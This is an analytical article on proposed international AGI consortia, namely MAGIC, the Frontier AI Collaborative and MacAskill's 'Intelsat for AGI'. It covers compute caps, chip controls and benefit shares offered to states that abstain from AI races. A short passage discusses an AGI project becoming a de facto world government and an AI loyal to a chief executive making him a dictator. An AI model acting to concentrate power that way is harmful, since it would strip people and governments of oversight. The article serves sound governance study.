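# International AGI consortia that pay states to give up their own projects

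## The bargain: a share of the benefits for staying out of the race

An international AGI consortium is a proposed organisation in which several governments would jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. In some proposals, the consortium would also give outside states access to its models, or a share of its revenue or equity, on condition that they do not build AGI themselves. No such consortium exists, so the case for and against it rests on treaty drafts, strategic argument, a few simple models, and precedents from communications satellites and nuclear energy.

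In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) recall that many scholars and policymakers of the early nuclear era wanted an "International Monopoly" over the new technology. They think governments should consider one for AI, along with two other options: a non-proliferation regime with norms of use, and limits on development that outsiders can verify. They argue that a monopoly would need less invasive monitoring, though it might erode national sovereignty. Verified limits face difficulties that may have no technical solution, and they find no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that lacked a ready substitute. They consider it too soon to say which option is most feasible. Newer proposals keep the monopoly and offer other states something in return for their consent.

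A joint project is an AGI effort that several governments sponsor and oversee together. A national project is one that a single state runs or backs, including through its companies. An abstaining state stays outside the joint project and agrees not to train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Its benefit share is what it receives in return.

### Why a state races, or tries to stop its rival

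The bargain responds to the fear that AGI might speed up AI research, so that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks) soon follows. Whoever gets there first might then hold a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all other states. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) collects concrete versions of this fear. (It defines AGI slightly differently, as AI that performs most cognitive tasks as well as the most competent humans.) Some analysts think such AI could locate and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or enable a missile defence that stops every missile. Either would leave the adversary without a nuclear deterrent.

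The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, arguing that countermeasures could thwart these approaches and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Other writers expect espionage to make any lead short-lived. Rendall and his co-authors reply that unjustified worries about a first strike could still make states quick to attack in a crisis. That seems right, and it matters for the bargain because a government acts on what it believes its rival is about to gain.

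Such a government can try to get there first with its own national project, or it can try to stop the rival by cutting off the rival's supply of chips, by sabotage, or in the worst case by war. Sabotage deterrence is the milder form of the second course: a state threatens to disable any project that seeks AI dominance, and hopes never to have to do it. The best-known account of it is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Each course gives the other side new grounds for fear, which scholars of international relations call a security dilemma.

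Racing is also dangerous for the state that expects to win. Rendall and colleagues identify three risks: the rival may overtake it, fear of a shift in power may start a war, and haste may make everyone lose control of the AI. Earlier arms races did not carry the third risk.

A joint project that shares its benefits would weaken two motives for racing. A state that receives part of the gains without paying for a race has less to win by racing, and it has less to fear from any one government if several oversee the project. It would also lose its share of the gains if it wrecked the project.

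A little algebra shows what the share has to achieve. Let being dominated count as 0 and winning the race alone as *W*. A state that races wins with probability *q* and spends *c* on trying, so racing is worth *qW − c*. If it abstains it gets a share worth *S*, provided the project keeps its word, to which the state gives probability *k*; otherwise it ends up dominated. Abstaining beats racing if

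*kS > qW − c*,

and it beats sabotage if *kS* is also larger than what the state could expect from disabling the project and living with the retaliation. Now put in some invented numbers, say *W* = 100 and *c* = 5. A state with a 10% chance of winning needs *kS* to be more than 5. With a 40% chance it needs more than 35, and if it gives the promise only even odds, the share itself has to be worth more than 70.

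A small share of the benefits could persuade states with little hope of winning the race, but the one or two that might win would need a very large share, and their abstention matters most. The sketch leaves out several things, most importantly the danger that a race ends badly even for the winner, which lowers *W* and makes the bargain easier. But it does show how much the bargain depends on *k*. A commitment problem arises when a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to break it and cannot now prove that it won't. A project that succeeds in building AGI would be strong enough to break its promise to share the benefits.

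### What an abstaining state gives up, and how others could check

The promise to abstain must be measurable, and most proposals measure it by computing power, or compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Developers make a model from data, algorithms and compute. Training, the stage in which the model learns from the data, takes more computation than any other part of development, and engineers count that computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Unlike compute, data and algorithms are easy to copy, and so is a trained model, because anyone can reproduce it by copying its weights, the numbers that make it up.

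A treaty can set a compute threshold, a number of FLOP above which training needs permission, with some hope of noticing violations. Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in one data centre and draws a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Computation is also easy to measure and report. Chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to deliver, and a small number of firms dominate several key steps in the production of AI chips.

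Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to this hope. Algorithms and hardware improve, so a fixed compute threshold permits more capable models each year. Some specialised models are dangerous even at low compute, and controls give states a reason to evade them or build a separate supply chain. Their list of possible compute policies includes a "joint AI megaproject", but they disagree widely among themselves about which of the policies would be desirable.

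### CERN or Intelsat

Most of the vocabulary comes from two existing institutions. One is CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, which its member states fund and govern together. In an AI project modeled on CERN, governments would share the cost of equipment that none would buy alone, and anyone could use what the researchers find.

Intelsat began in 1964 as an intergovernmental consortium that built and ran a worldwide system of communications satellites. An AI consortium modeled on it would be a commercial utility whose participants invest money, earn a return and cast votes weighted by their stakes.

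A laboratory that publishes its model weights has nothing left to withhold from a state that breaks its promise. Rewarding states for staying out of the race therefore suits the utility better than the open laboratory, and a CERN-type project that wanted to offer such rewards would have to keep its most valuable results closed.

### Members, recipients and abstainers

Participating countries are in different positions, though proposals often group them together. Governing members pay for the joint project, vote on what it does and oversee it. This control gives them assurance, because they can see what the project is building and object to it.

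Recipients get benefits but no vote, and they don't have to give anything up. Most states could not train a frontier model anyway, so a transfer to them is redistribution or aid and does not remove a competitor from the race. There may still be excellent reasons for it.

Abstaining states have little or no vote, but they give up their own projects, and their share of the benefits compensates them for that. Under the philosopher William MacAskill's draft treaty for an Intelsat-like project, a non-member that meets the conditions has the legal status of "good standing" and receives benefits. The conditions are essential. If a charter promises AGI's benefits to all humanity regardless of conduct, a state gets its share whether it abstains or races, so the promise doesn't affect its choice.

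The benefits on offer differ in what they are worth and in how easily the project or its members could take them back.

| Benefit | What the abstaining state receives | What it has to rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Model access | Use of the project's AI, over a network or in its own data centres | Operators who could close a networked service to it at any time |
| Revenue | Regular payments out of what the project earns | Honest accounts and continued payment |
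| Equity | Ownership of part of the project, with a claim on future profits | Courts and governments that uphold the title |
| Chips | Hardware for running AI at home | Export licences and a supply of replacements |
| Trade | Lower tariffs, or entry to markets and supply chains | Domestic politics in the member states |
| Security promises | A pledge not to attack it, or to defend it | Members' conduct once they have AGI |

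Shares of revenue and equity are more attractive than a fixed payment because they grow with the project's success, while a fixed payment could look trivial next to what AGI earns. Sharing chips is awkward because enough of them in one place would let the recipient do the training it agreed to give up. Access is already a source of tension between governments. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, complained in December 2026 that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technologies over the past year, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii*.

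### How things stood in December 2026

Two states, the United States and China, could plausibly run a national project, both largely through companies. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, judges that America has the advantage but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, thinks China is probably "many years behind" in building its own chips, though he said this while defending his government's export policy. Talk of a race is most prominent in Washington. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme for AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, whereas Rendall and colleagues do not think China yet appears bent on racing to superintelligence.

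The United States and China set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI when Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, and agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents. Their official texts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except that the American one says "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

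US-China talks have produced little so far. Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced new curbs on Chinese companies' use of American AI chips in overseas data centres. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle to explore an incident notification mechanism, whose scope and operation are still unclear. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent then told CNBC that both presidents wanted a human involved in any major military action. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government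 has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

All of this concerns accidents and misunderstandings, not joint development. Trump does not want to share the American lead with China, and VOA quotes McGuire's view that the September results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. In Shenzhen, Trump said that his country opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi has meanwhile offered developing states help with AI and proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). The reported offers do not require states to give up their own projects. If they materialise, a state that can get decent models for free will want more than that in exchange for promising to stay out of the race.

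Other governments have moved towards oversight. Twenty-two leaders, including those of Germany, Canada and the European Commission, called on 21 September for mandatory safety tests and asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) does not list the United States, China, Britain or France among the signatories.

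The nearest thing to a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched on 2 December with the support of the European Commission. It is to be a non-profit laboratory for open science, working on models of the physical world, learning methods and simulation. According to Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the countries are collaborating because no European country or company can assemble the necessary computing power, capital and talent alone. A consortium of states will own the laboratory and other states may join, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, but the founders have not yet settled the licences for its results. This follows the CERN model fairly closely. The launch plans contain no promise by the founders to give up national efforts and no payment to outsiders for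 abstaining.

The budget also shows how far seven willing states are from the frontier. The founders speak of more than €1 billion, including €800 million that private partners have pledged over five years. Each of the largest American technology companies spends several times that on data centres and equipment in a month. The participating countries plan to contribute 100 million hours a year on GPUs, the usual chips for AI, which is equivalent to running about 11,400 chips continuously. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a fair figure for Nvidia's H100, the total is roughly 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) a year. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated that training one 2025 model, xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. On chips of that class, EFAI would need its entire allowance for more than three years to repeat that training.

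## One exclusive laboratory for all states: MAGIC and the CERN model

The states behind EFAI remain free to run their own AI projects. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a much stricter arrangement in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its signatories would forbid everyone else to do so, including their own companies, and would share in what the laboratory achieved. The paper gives no fixed definition of AGI and notes that some people use the word for superintelligence.

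### The case for a monopoly

Hausenloy and colleagues think that auditing a model after training, which some proposals of the time relied on, is too late, because a powerful system might improve rapidly during training and become dangerous before any audit. Governments likewise don't wait for someone to engineer a biological weapon before regulating it. They conclude that overseers would have to watch training as it happens and abort it at signs of dangerous capabilities, and that all training of such systems should therefore take place in one facility and be banned everywhere else.

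The last step doesn't quite follow, since a national regulator could station inspectors at a company's data centre and give them the power to stop a training run. A monopoly is more useful for removing competitive pressure. AI that people can understand and keep within bounds will probably perform worse for the same money. Researchers call this loss of performance the safety tax, and a developer who accepts it loses customers to one who doesn't. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that their proposed safer designs could not compete with today's opaque models if developers give the opaque models more compute. If nobody else may build opaque models, MAGIC can take as long as it needs to develop safer ones.

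Sastry and colleagues add that it may be more efficient to keep development safe and secure in one international institution than in many places. States with no chance of winning a race would also gain some say over a technology that a few American companies now direct.

### Exclusive: how the ban would work

The proposed limit is 10²⁴ FLOP. Several steps lead from that number to a working ban:

1. Signatories make it illegal for anyone except MAGIC to train a model with more computation than this. Developers above a second, lower threshold may go ahead but have to report to national authorities and admit auditors.
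2. Each signatory orders the cloud-computing companies on its territory, which rent out data centres, to refuse larger runs.
3. Signatories verify that the others enforce the rule, which may require physical access to data centres.
4. They track AI chips, for example in a "chip directory". In 2023 most commercial buyers could get such chips and nobody recorded where they went.
5. They refuse to export AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to states that have not signed, and to signatories that break the rules.

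Hausenloy and colleagues expect the second step to need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of their customers' training runs. Chip ownership has since become more concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held around 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. A government would therefore have few companies to instruct. But Google and Meta train large models on their own chips, so they would have to enforce the order on themselves, and somebody else would have to check that they did. It would be even harder to find a data centre that a state wants to hide.

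*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) puts the ban into treaty language. The draft keeps the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and sets the lower threshold at 10²¹. States would have to prohibit training, possessing or using any system above the limit. They would also promise to negotiate in good faith over an agency that would verify the ban, study powerful AI and adjust the thresholds, but the treaty itself would not create a joint laboratory. A government that signed would have to give up its own project at once and would get the joint one later, only if the negotiations succeeded.

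*Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) also gives MAGIC an emergency role. Regulators would maintain a "kill switch", meaning the staff, communication lines and legal powers to halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. They would practise regularly, for instance by having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

MAGIC would also set and update the compute threshold, so the laboratory would decide how far its own monopoly extends. Under the draft treaty, the agency could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI safely. The draft's main outside check is a yearly conference of member states in Geneva, which would review the threshold.

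### The 2023 limit against today's models

The limit of 10²⁴ FLOP was strict from the start. Miotti described it as around the size of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's GPT-4, released seven months before the proposal, already far exceeded it. The table compares the limit with later models, using figures from Epoch AI and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

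| Model or rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of MAGIC's limit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | about 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120B (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁴ | 5 |
| EU AI Act, threshold for "systemic risk" | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 21 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 |

The figures for models are estimates, but GPT-4's would have to be twenty times too high for the model to fall under the limit. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had counted 33 public models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above that level by the end of 2028. The median projection in Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) is more than 200 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2030.

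In 2023, MAGIC's limit on training runs would mostly have stopped a few companies from training successors to their best models. Today it would also outlaw routine work by many second-tier developers. A single run using 1% of EFAI's planned yearly computing allowance would exceed it. Another problem is that anyone can download the weights of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B. A cloud company can refuse to train the next such model, but neither cloud companies nor export controls can recall the copies people already have.

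Meanwhile, developers can do more beneath the limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. On that trend, 10²⁴ FLOP in late 2026 achieves roughly what 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP did three years earlier, slightly more than GPT-4's training took. Hausenloy and colleagues foresaw this problem and proposed lowering the threshold over time. To hold the permitted capability at its 2023 level, MAGIC would by now have had to lower the threshold to about 4 × 10²² FLOP.

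At the H100 speed used earlier for EFAI, a run at the original limit takes 1,000 chips one month, while a run at the lowered limit takes only 16 chips ten weeks. Far more people can get 16 chips than 1,000, so policing cloud companies would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues keep the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in a draft agreement that doesn't include a joint laboratory. They would forbid anyone to gather chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

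A new version of MAGIC could instead set the limit just above today's largest known runs. Governments agreeing to this is easier to imagine, because it would affect only a few companies and no existing products. However, they would have to accept private models as capable as today's best, and the limit would soon become less effective. If the same trend continues for three more years, a developer could match a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP with less than 2 × 10²⁵. MAGIC's general design can work with a different limit, but with each year of delay, signatories must either give up more or get less protection.

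### Safety-focused and secure

Researchers at the laboratory would start with models about as large as GPT-4 and make them more limited and easier to interpret. They would first try to build a provably safe system that matches existing capabilities, and only then slowly make it more capable. If they found no proof, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough, so the programme for which signatories gave up their own projects might stall for years. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that they have no substantial evidence for safer designs, only a theoretical possibility.

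The research is also hazardous. If MAGIC learned to get GPT-4's abilities out of a much smaller opaque model, others could apply the same technique to the largest models to get a far more powerful system, or use it below the compute threshold to get around the ban. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore propose vetting results before releasing them, even to researchers in signatory states. This is a sensible precaution, but MAGIC would have to withhold some of its most valuable findings from the states that had paid for them.

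The laboratory would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, with its sensitive systems cut off from the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks, have their private lives monitored, and face prison if they revealed secrets. Contracts would bar them from similar work after they left, but these would bind a scientist who returned to a rival power only if that power chose to enforce them. Hausenloy and colleagues are encouraged by the Manhattan Project, which the American military kept secret from 1942 to 1946 although some 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Soviet agents inside the project passed its designs to Moscow, which weakens the precedent.

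They accept that centralisation could slow innovation and that several groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, but acknowledge that this would be harder to secure and control than a single laboratory.

### Collective: what signatories get

All states could join, and Hausenloy and colleagues want credible commitments to this early on. They recognize that this conflicts with security, because the risk that someone takes dangerous knowledge home grows with the number of nationalities in the laboratory. They therefore want many states to take part in the moratorium but only a few in the most advanced research. The other states would still receive economic benefits and live in a safer world, which they consider a strong reason to join. Although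 the proposal calls them members, most signatories would thus abstain from advanced AI development and receive a share of the benefits.

States that refused to sign would face the chip controls, and Miotti also proposes diplomatic pressure and sanctions. In the earlier inequality, *kS > qW − c*, chip controls reduce *q*, a state's chance of winning the race, and raise *c*, the cost of competing. A smaller share *S* is then enough to make staying out of the race worthwhile.

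Chip controls work against countries that have to import their chips, but not against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading ones, and they will become less effective against China as its own industry improves. Both countries would need other reasons to want the treaty. Hausenloy and colleagues name both as possible champions of MAGIC but, apart from safety, offer the leading country little in exchange for its lead. They want an "equitable" distribution of benefits but don't explain how to calculate each state's share or what a state could do if it didn't receive its share.

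MAGIC's proponents expect the first benefits to be scientific. The laboratory would start with narrow AI for specific problems, which is safer, and build on AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. This work might produce treatments for cancer or ways to extend life. Sharing a discovery with one more country costs next to nothing, so signatories wouldn't have to fight over how to divide the benefits. MAGIC would move on to general-purpose AI only if it judged this safe enough. General-purpose AI could automate a large fraction of human work, and members would then need a rule for dividing the profits.

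This order is sensible for safety, but it gives states only a weak incentive to join. A published cure helps countries that refused to sign, and governments would find it very hard to withhold a cancer drug from patients there. Members could withhold profits much more easily, but profits come last and may never come. In the early years a signatory would get little that other states didn't also get, so the chip controls would have to supply most of the pressure. Miotti's draft treaty weakens the incentive further, because its parties would work in good faith towards distributing the benefits of safe AI "globally", without requiring recipients to have signed the treaty or kept its rules.

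Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that they leave aside political feasibility, which is their largest omission. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries with oversight of most advanced AI development would impose national moratoria, which could grow into a treaty and then into MAGIC. Under Miotti's timetable, governments would see the treaty six months after Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and most major AI powers would sign within a year of the summit. None of that happened. Miotti also cited polls in which 82% of Americans preferred to slow AI development and 78% of Britons supported a "global watchdog", but people who support a watchdog may not support sharing a laboratory with a rival power.

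The MAGIC proposal's main precedent for its treaty is the Montreal Protocol, under which states phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry had substitutes for those chemicals, whereas MAGIC would have to invent its substitute, safe advanced AI, after the ban had taken effect. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager found no clear precedent for this kind of case among powerful military technologies.

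### Access without a monopoly: the Frontier AI Collaborative

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes a milder scheme, which would reward states for accepting rules on AI without restricting AI development to one laboratory. Its "Frontier AI Collaborative" would be a partnership of governments and companies that develops advanced AI or buys access to it from existing developers. Its models are Gavi, the alliance that negotiates bulk purchases of vaccines for poor countries, and the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

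The Collaborative would mainly provide development aid. It would adapt AI to languages and needs that private firms neglect, charge prices that poorer users can pay, and help with training and infrastructure. Ho and colleagues also discuss uses they call more speculative. Membership, with access to the Collaborative's safe technology, could reward states for joining a governance regime, such as one that tightens regulation or restricts military AI. A neutral coalition with powerful AI might also make the great powers race less intensely, because falling behind would have less serious consequences. The Collaborative could also use its models for defence, by repairing weak points in critical infrastructure or giving experts a head start on threats that other AI systems may soon pose.

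Ho and colleagues doubt that the Collaborative could do this without spreading dangerous technology. An AI strong enough to defend a country against other AI would probably come from a highly capable general model, which a malicious user could use for attacks. Users can train an imitation of a widely available model on its answers, and thieves may be able to copy its weights from the machines that run it. But if the Collaborative distributes only harmless systems, it has less to offer a government that could build something stronger.

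The remedies Ho and colleagues consider include strict limits on where the weights may go and the exclusion of states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. The drawback of exclusion is that those may be the states whose restraint matters most. An alternative they consider is to make participation in the governance regime a condition of membership, which is closer to a bargain. They leave open whether anyone can find the right balance.

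They also warn that access alone may do little for people in poor countries, who often lack the education, infrastructure and local businesses to use it. Two states with the same access to a model may therefore benefit very differently, and a poor one might prefer money. MAGIC would largely avoid the danger of diffusion in its early years because it would keep its models in-house and share only the discoveries made with them.

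### CERN-type plans that ban nothing

Miotti calls MAGIC a "CERN for AI", but the phrase is older and usually describes a far less restrictive project. *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces one early call to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wanted an international collaboration on the scale of CERN that would bring together scientists from many disciplines, fund ambitious basic research and share its results globally. Sastry and colleagues distinguish later versions by their aims. A "CERN for AI for Good" would work on public goods such as clean energy and medicine, while a "CERN for AI Safety" would study how to understand and control AI.

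Ho and colleagues describe a version of the safety laboratory, which they call the AI Safety Project. It would have large computing resources and recruit leading researchers from around the world, and companies would agree to give it access to their models. This access is the project's weak point, because outside researchers with deep access could copy a model's weights or learn how to rebuild it, which gives companies good reason to refuse. The project might also draw safety experts away from the companies where they are most useful. To attract members, it would publish its safety findings and license its commercially valuable inventions to member states at affordable prices. Ho and colleagues cite CERN as an example of this practice.

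CERN needs no law against rival particle colliders because hardly anyone could afford one. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor that 35 nations are building in France, as laboratories that control a technology by concentrating physical resources. Cost does not keep rivals out of AI, where private companies already outspend the governments that are pooling their money in EFAI. MAGIC can therefore be exclusive only if rival projects are prohibited.

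A CERN-type plan without a ban is much easier to start, as EFAI's founders have shown. It may produce safety research that every developer can use, but it gives no member a reason to end its national project. Sastry and colleagues report the argument that everyone should share the benefits of such a laboratory because everyone bears some of the risk from AI. That is a reasonable claim about fairness, and it applies equally to people whose governments are racing to build AGI.

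## A coalition that gives equity to states that abstain: "Intelsat for AGI"

MAGIC would ask the leading AI power to give up its lead and offer it little in return. William MacAskill starts from what the United States might accept. In January 2026 he proposed a project he calls "Intelsat for AGI" in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very capable AI. The paper includes a draft treaty in plain English as an appendix. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that the world can get most of the benefits of an international project even if other countries have a real say in only a few decisions and the United States runs everything else day to day.

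MacAskill presents the plan as work in progress, from a line of research he doesn't currently intend to pursue. He expects many of its details to be wrong and made it concrete so that others could find the mistakes. He also thinks some event might suddenly change political sentiment, and governments would then need a design quickly. In the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he says he has become more hesitant about the plan since first writing it. He now thinks it more likely that AI improving its own software would speed up progress only modestly, and that ordinary commercial incentives will lead companies to make AI that does what people intend. Either would make the project less necessary.

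### Nine founders and a contractor

The project would begin with nine governments. Five of them, the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, already share intelligence through Five Eyes. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because makers of advanced chips depend on companies there. MacAskill leaves out China because he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder, and Taiwan, home of the chipmaker TSMC, to make it easier for China to join later. Ideally, a few of the other democracies would form a coalition before talking to the United States, so that they could bargain harder and later act as a stronger check on American power.

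Others could join by buying equity and accepting the rules. The draft treaty names China and the European Union as possible members. Taiwan could invest as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization. Companies worth more than $1 trillion could also buy shares, which would give them part of the profits but no vote.

Member countries promise not to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP without the organisation's approval and oversight. The overseers would verify that the model is not gaining a meaningful ability to automate AI research. The limit is a thousand times MAGIC's and about twice the estimate for Grok 4. At the H100 speed used earlier for EFAI, a run of that size would need about 290,000 chips running for a hundred days, which would be hard to hide. EFAI's entire yearly computing allowance is a seventh of the limit. Most governments could therefore make the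 promise without changing their current work or plans.

The approval procedure also makes the ban narrower than MAGIC's. A member could let a company train a very large model for weather or medicine, for example. Forethought's series includes an argument for a narrow approach, in which an international project would restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and encourage helpful ones such as forecasting. This might weaken the incentive to race and win industry's support. MacAskill is uncertain whether it is technically feasible. The doubt is serious because much of AI research is programming, and a model that programs well for other purposes will also help AI researchers.

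The organisation would contract one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build AGI, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. It would own the resulting models and eventually develop superintelligence. MacAskill accepts that this would make AGI arrive sooner. But he thinks a project far ahead of its competitors could pause for a few months at critical moments, and he values those months more than a later start because AI systems could by then do much of the safety research.

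He also thinks governments should begin fairly soon. On current trends, he writes, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and parliaments may balk at spending that much on one project, let alone the $10 trillion that a run ten times larger might cost.

### How a state keeps its good standing

A non-member is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and has not carried out cyberattacks or other aggressive action against member countries. A state therefore loses its benefits if it responds to a rival's AGI project either by racing to build its own or by sabotaging the rival's.

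The condition on cyberattacks has no start date. The United States and its allies have accused China and Russia of hacking them for years, so on a literal reading neither country would qualify at the start. Negotiators would have to add a cut-off date or an amnesty. They would also have to specify whether espionage counts as aggression, since stealing model weights is the form of cheating that MacAskill most wants to discourage.

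The benefits differ by status as follows.

| | Member country | Non-member in good standing | Country not in good standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits | A share in proportion to its investment, besides what non-members get | A share of a reserved pool | None |
| AI models | May buy access to those the project releases | The same | No access |
| Trade in AI-related products | Yes | Yes | Excluded |
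| Frontier chips (H100 or better) | May buy them | Not among its benefits | Excluded |
| Sovereignty | Members pledge not to use AI to violate it | The same | No pledge |
| Newly valuable resources | A "fair share" | The same | No claim |
| Decisions | Influence through votes | None listed | None |

MacAskill's summary of the plan calls the access cheap, but the treaty text only gives states the right to buy it. A project with a monopoly could charge a lot, and an abstaining state would get back only a small part of the profit. A right to buy at a stated price, or at the price members pay, would be worth much more to that state.

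Losing access to advanced chips may be the largest hidden drawback of abstaining. The treaty text lists the ability to buy chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, only as a benefit of membership. Countries use these chips to run models as well as to train them, so a state that never planned to train anything near 10²⁷ FLOP might lose the means to run AI at home and have to rely on the project's servers. That gives governments a strong reason to become members, but it makes abstaining a worse deal than the compute threshold suggests.

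Exclusion from AI-related trade could also be much harsher than it sounds. If AI designs or makes most products, a ban on trade in AI-generated goods would ban nearly all trade. Imposing it on China would be very expensive for Germany, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which export a lot there. Enforcement needs a two-thirds vote, and these countries might well vote against it.

### Why not an American, private or UN project?

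MacAskill most wants an AGI project to be politically feasible. After that, he wants it to have at least a short-term monopoly on AGI development, to protect against any one country controlling superintelligence, and to benefit outsiders who might otherwise race, steal or attack. He thinks most of the gains come from the monopoly and from preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. He compares his coalition with three alternatives.

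MacAskill prefers the coalition to a project run by the United States alone because the coalition's members would constrain one another, other countries would regard it as more legitimate, and a formal agreement to share benefits would be more likely. By pooling resources, the members might also get further ahead of competitors. That lead would give them more room to pause and reduce the pressure to build dangerous military applications. A US-only project, however, would involve less bureaucracy and fewer people who could leak secrets.

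Regulated private development keeps power more dispersed than an international project would, and probably produces more innovation. But competing companies have less time to deal with safety problems, and governments may protect model weights better. MacAskill is most troubled by this comparison. His main doubts about an international project are that it would be very unusual, that it might make slow or bad decisions, and that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated companies would.

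A UN-led project would be more legitimate than his coalition and more likely to include China. But he thinks it would be less feasible, because a dispute in the Security Council could paralyse it and its founders would have to concede more to authoritarian governments. He admits that leaving China out could lead to racing or conflict.

MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) give a further argument for a coalition in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*. They argue that whoever controls the first AGI project decides which principles its AI follows. If AGI quickly leads to superintelligence, the project could automate almost the whole economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. It would then be a world government in practice, even if nobody intended it. Corporate boards are not designed to hold that kind of power, and an AI loyal to a chief executive could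 make him a dictator. They expect a government to seize such a company anyway, probably in haste and without partners.

They illustrate the case for involving several governments with a calculation. Suppose the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of wanting to rule as an autocrat. If one leader controls the project, the risk is 20%. If four leaders would have to conspire, it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The calculation assumes that the leaders' characters are independent, although political movements often spread across borders. It also assumes that all four would have to conspire, which depends on the project's voting rules.

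MacAskill and Hadshar see much less to gain from expanding a coalition to include all countries. By their count, moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only one more. This is a reasonable way to think about the diversity of moral views among those who decide, but it won't persuade a government outside the coalition, whose citizens would still have no representation.

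### What China would get

The draft divides the equity like this:

| Holder | Share of equity | How it gets the shares |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Invests in proportion |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Invest in proportion |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | From a reserved pool: half in equal parts per country, half by population |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% | Buy in stages |

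MacAskill does not work out what any particular country would receive. The calculation here uses rounded current populations and assumes that the nine founders are the coalition's only members, that all 184 other UN member states abstain and stay in good standing, and that only non-members of the coalition draw on the pool.

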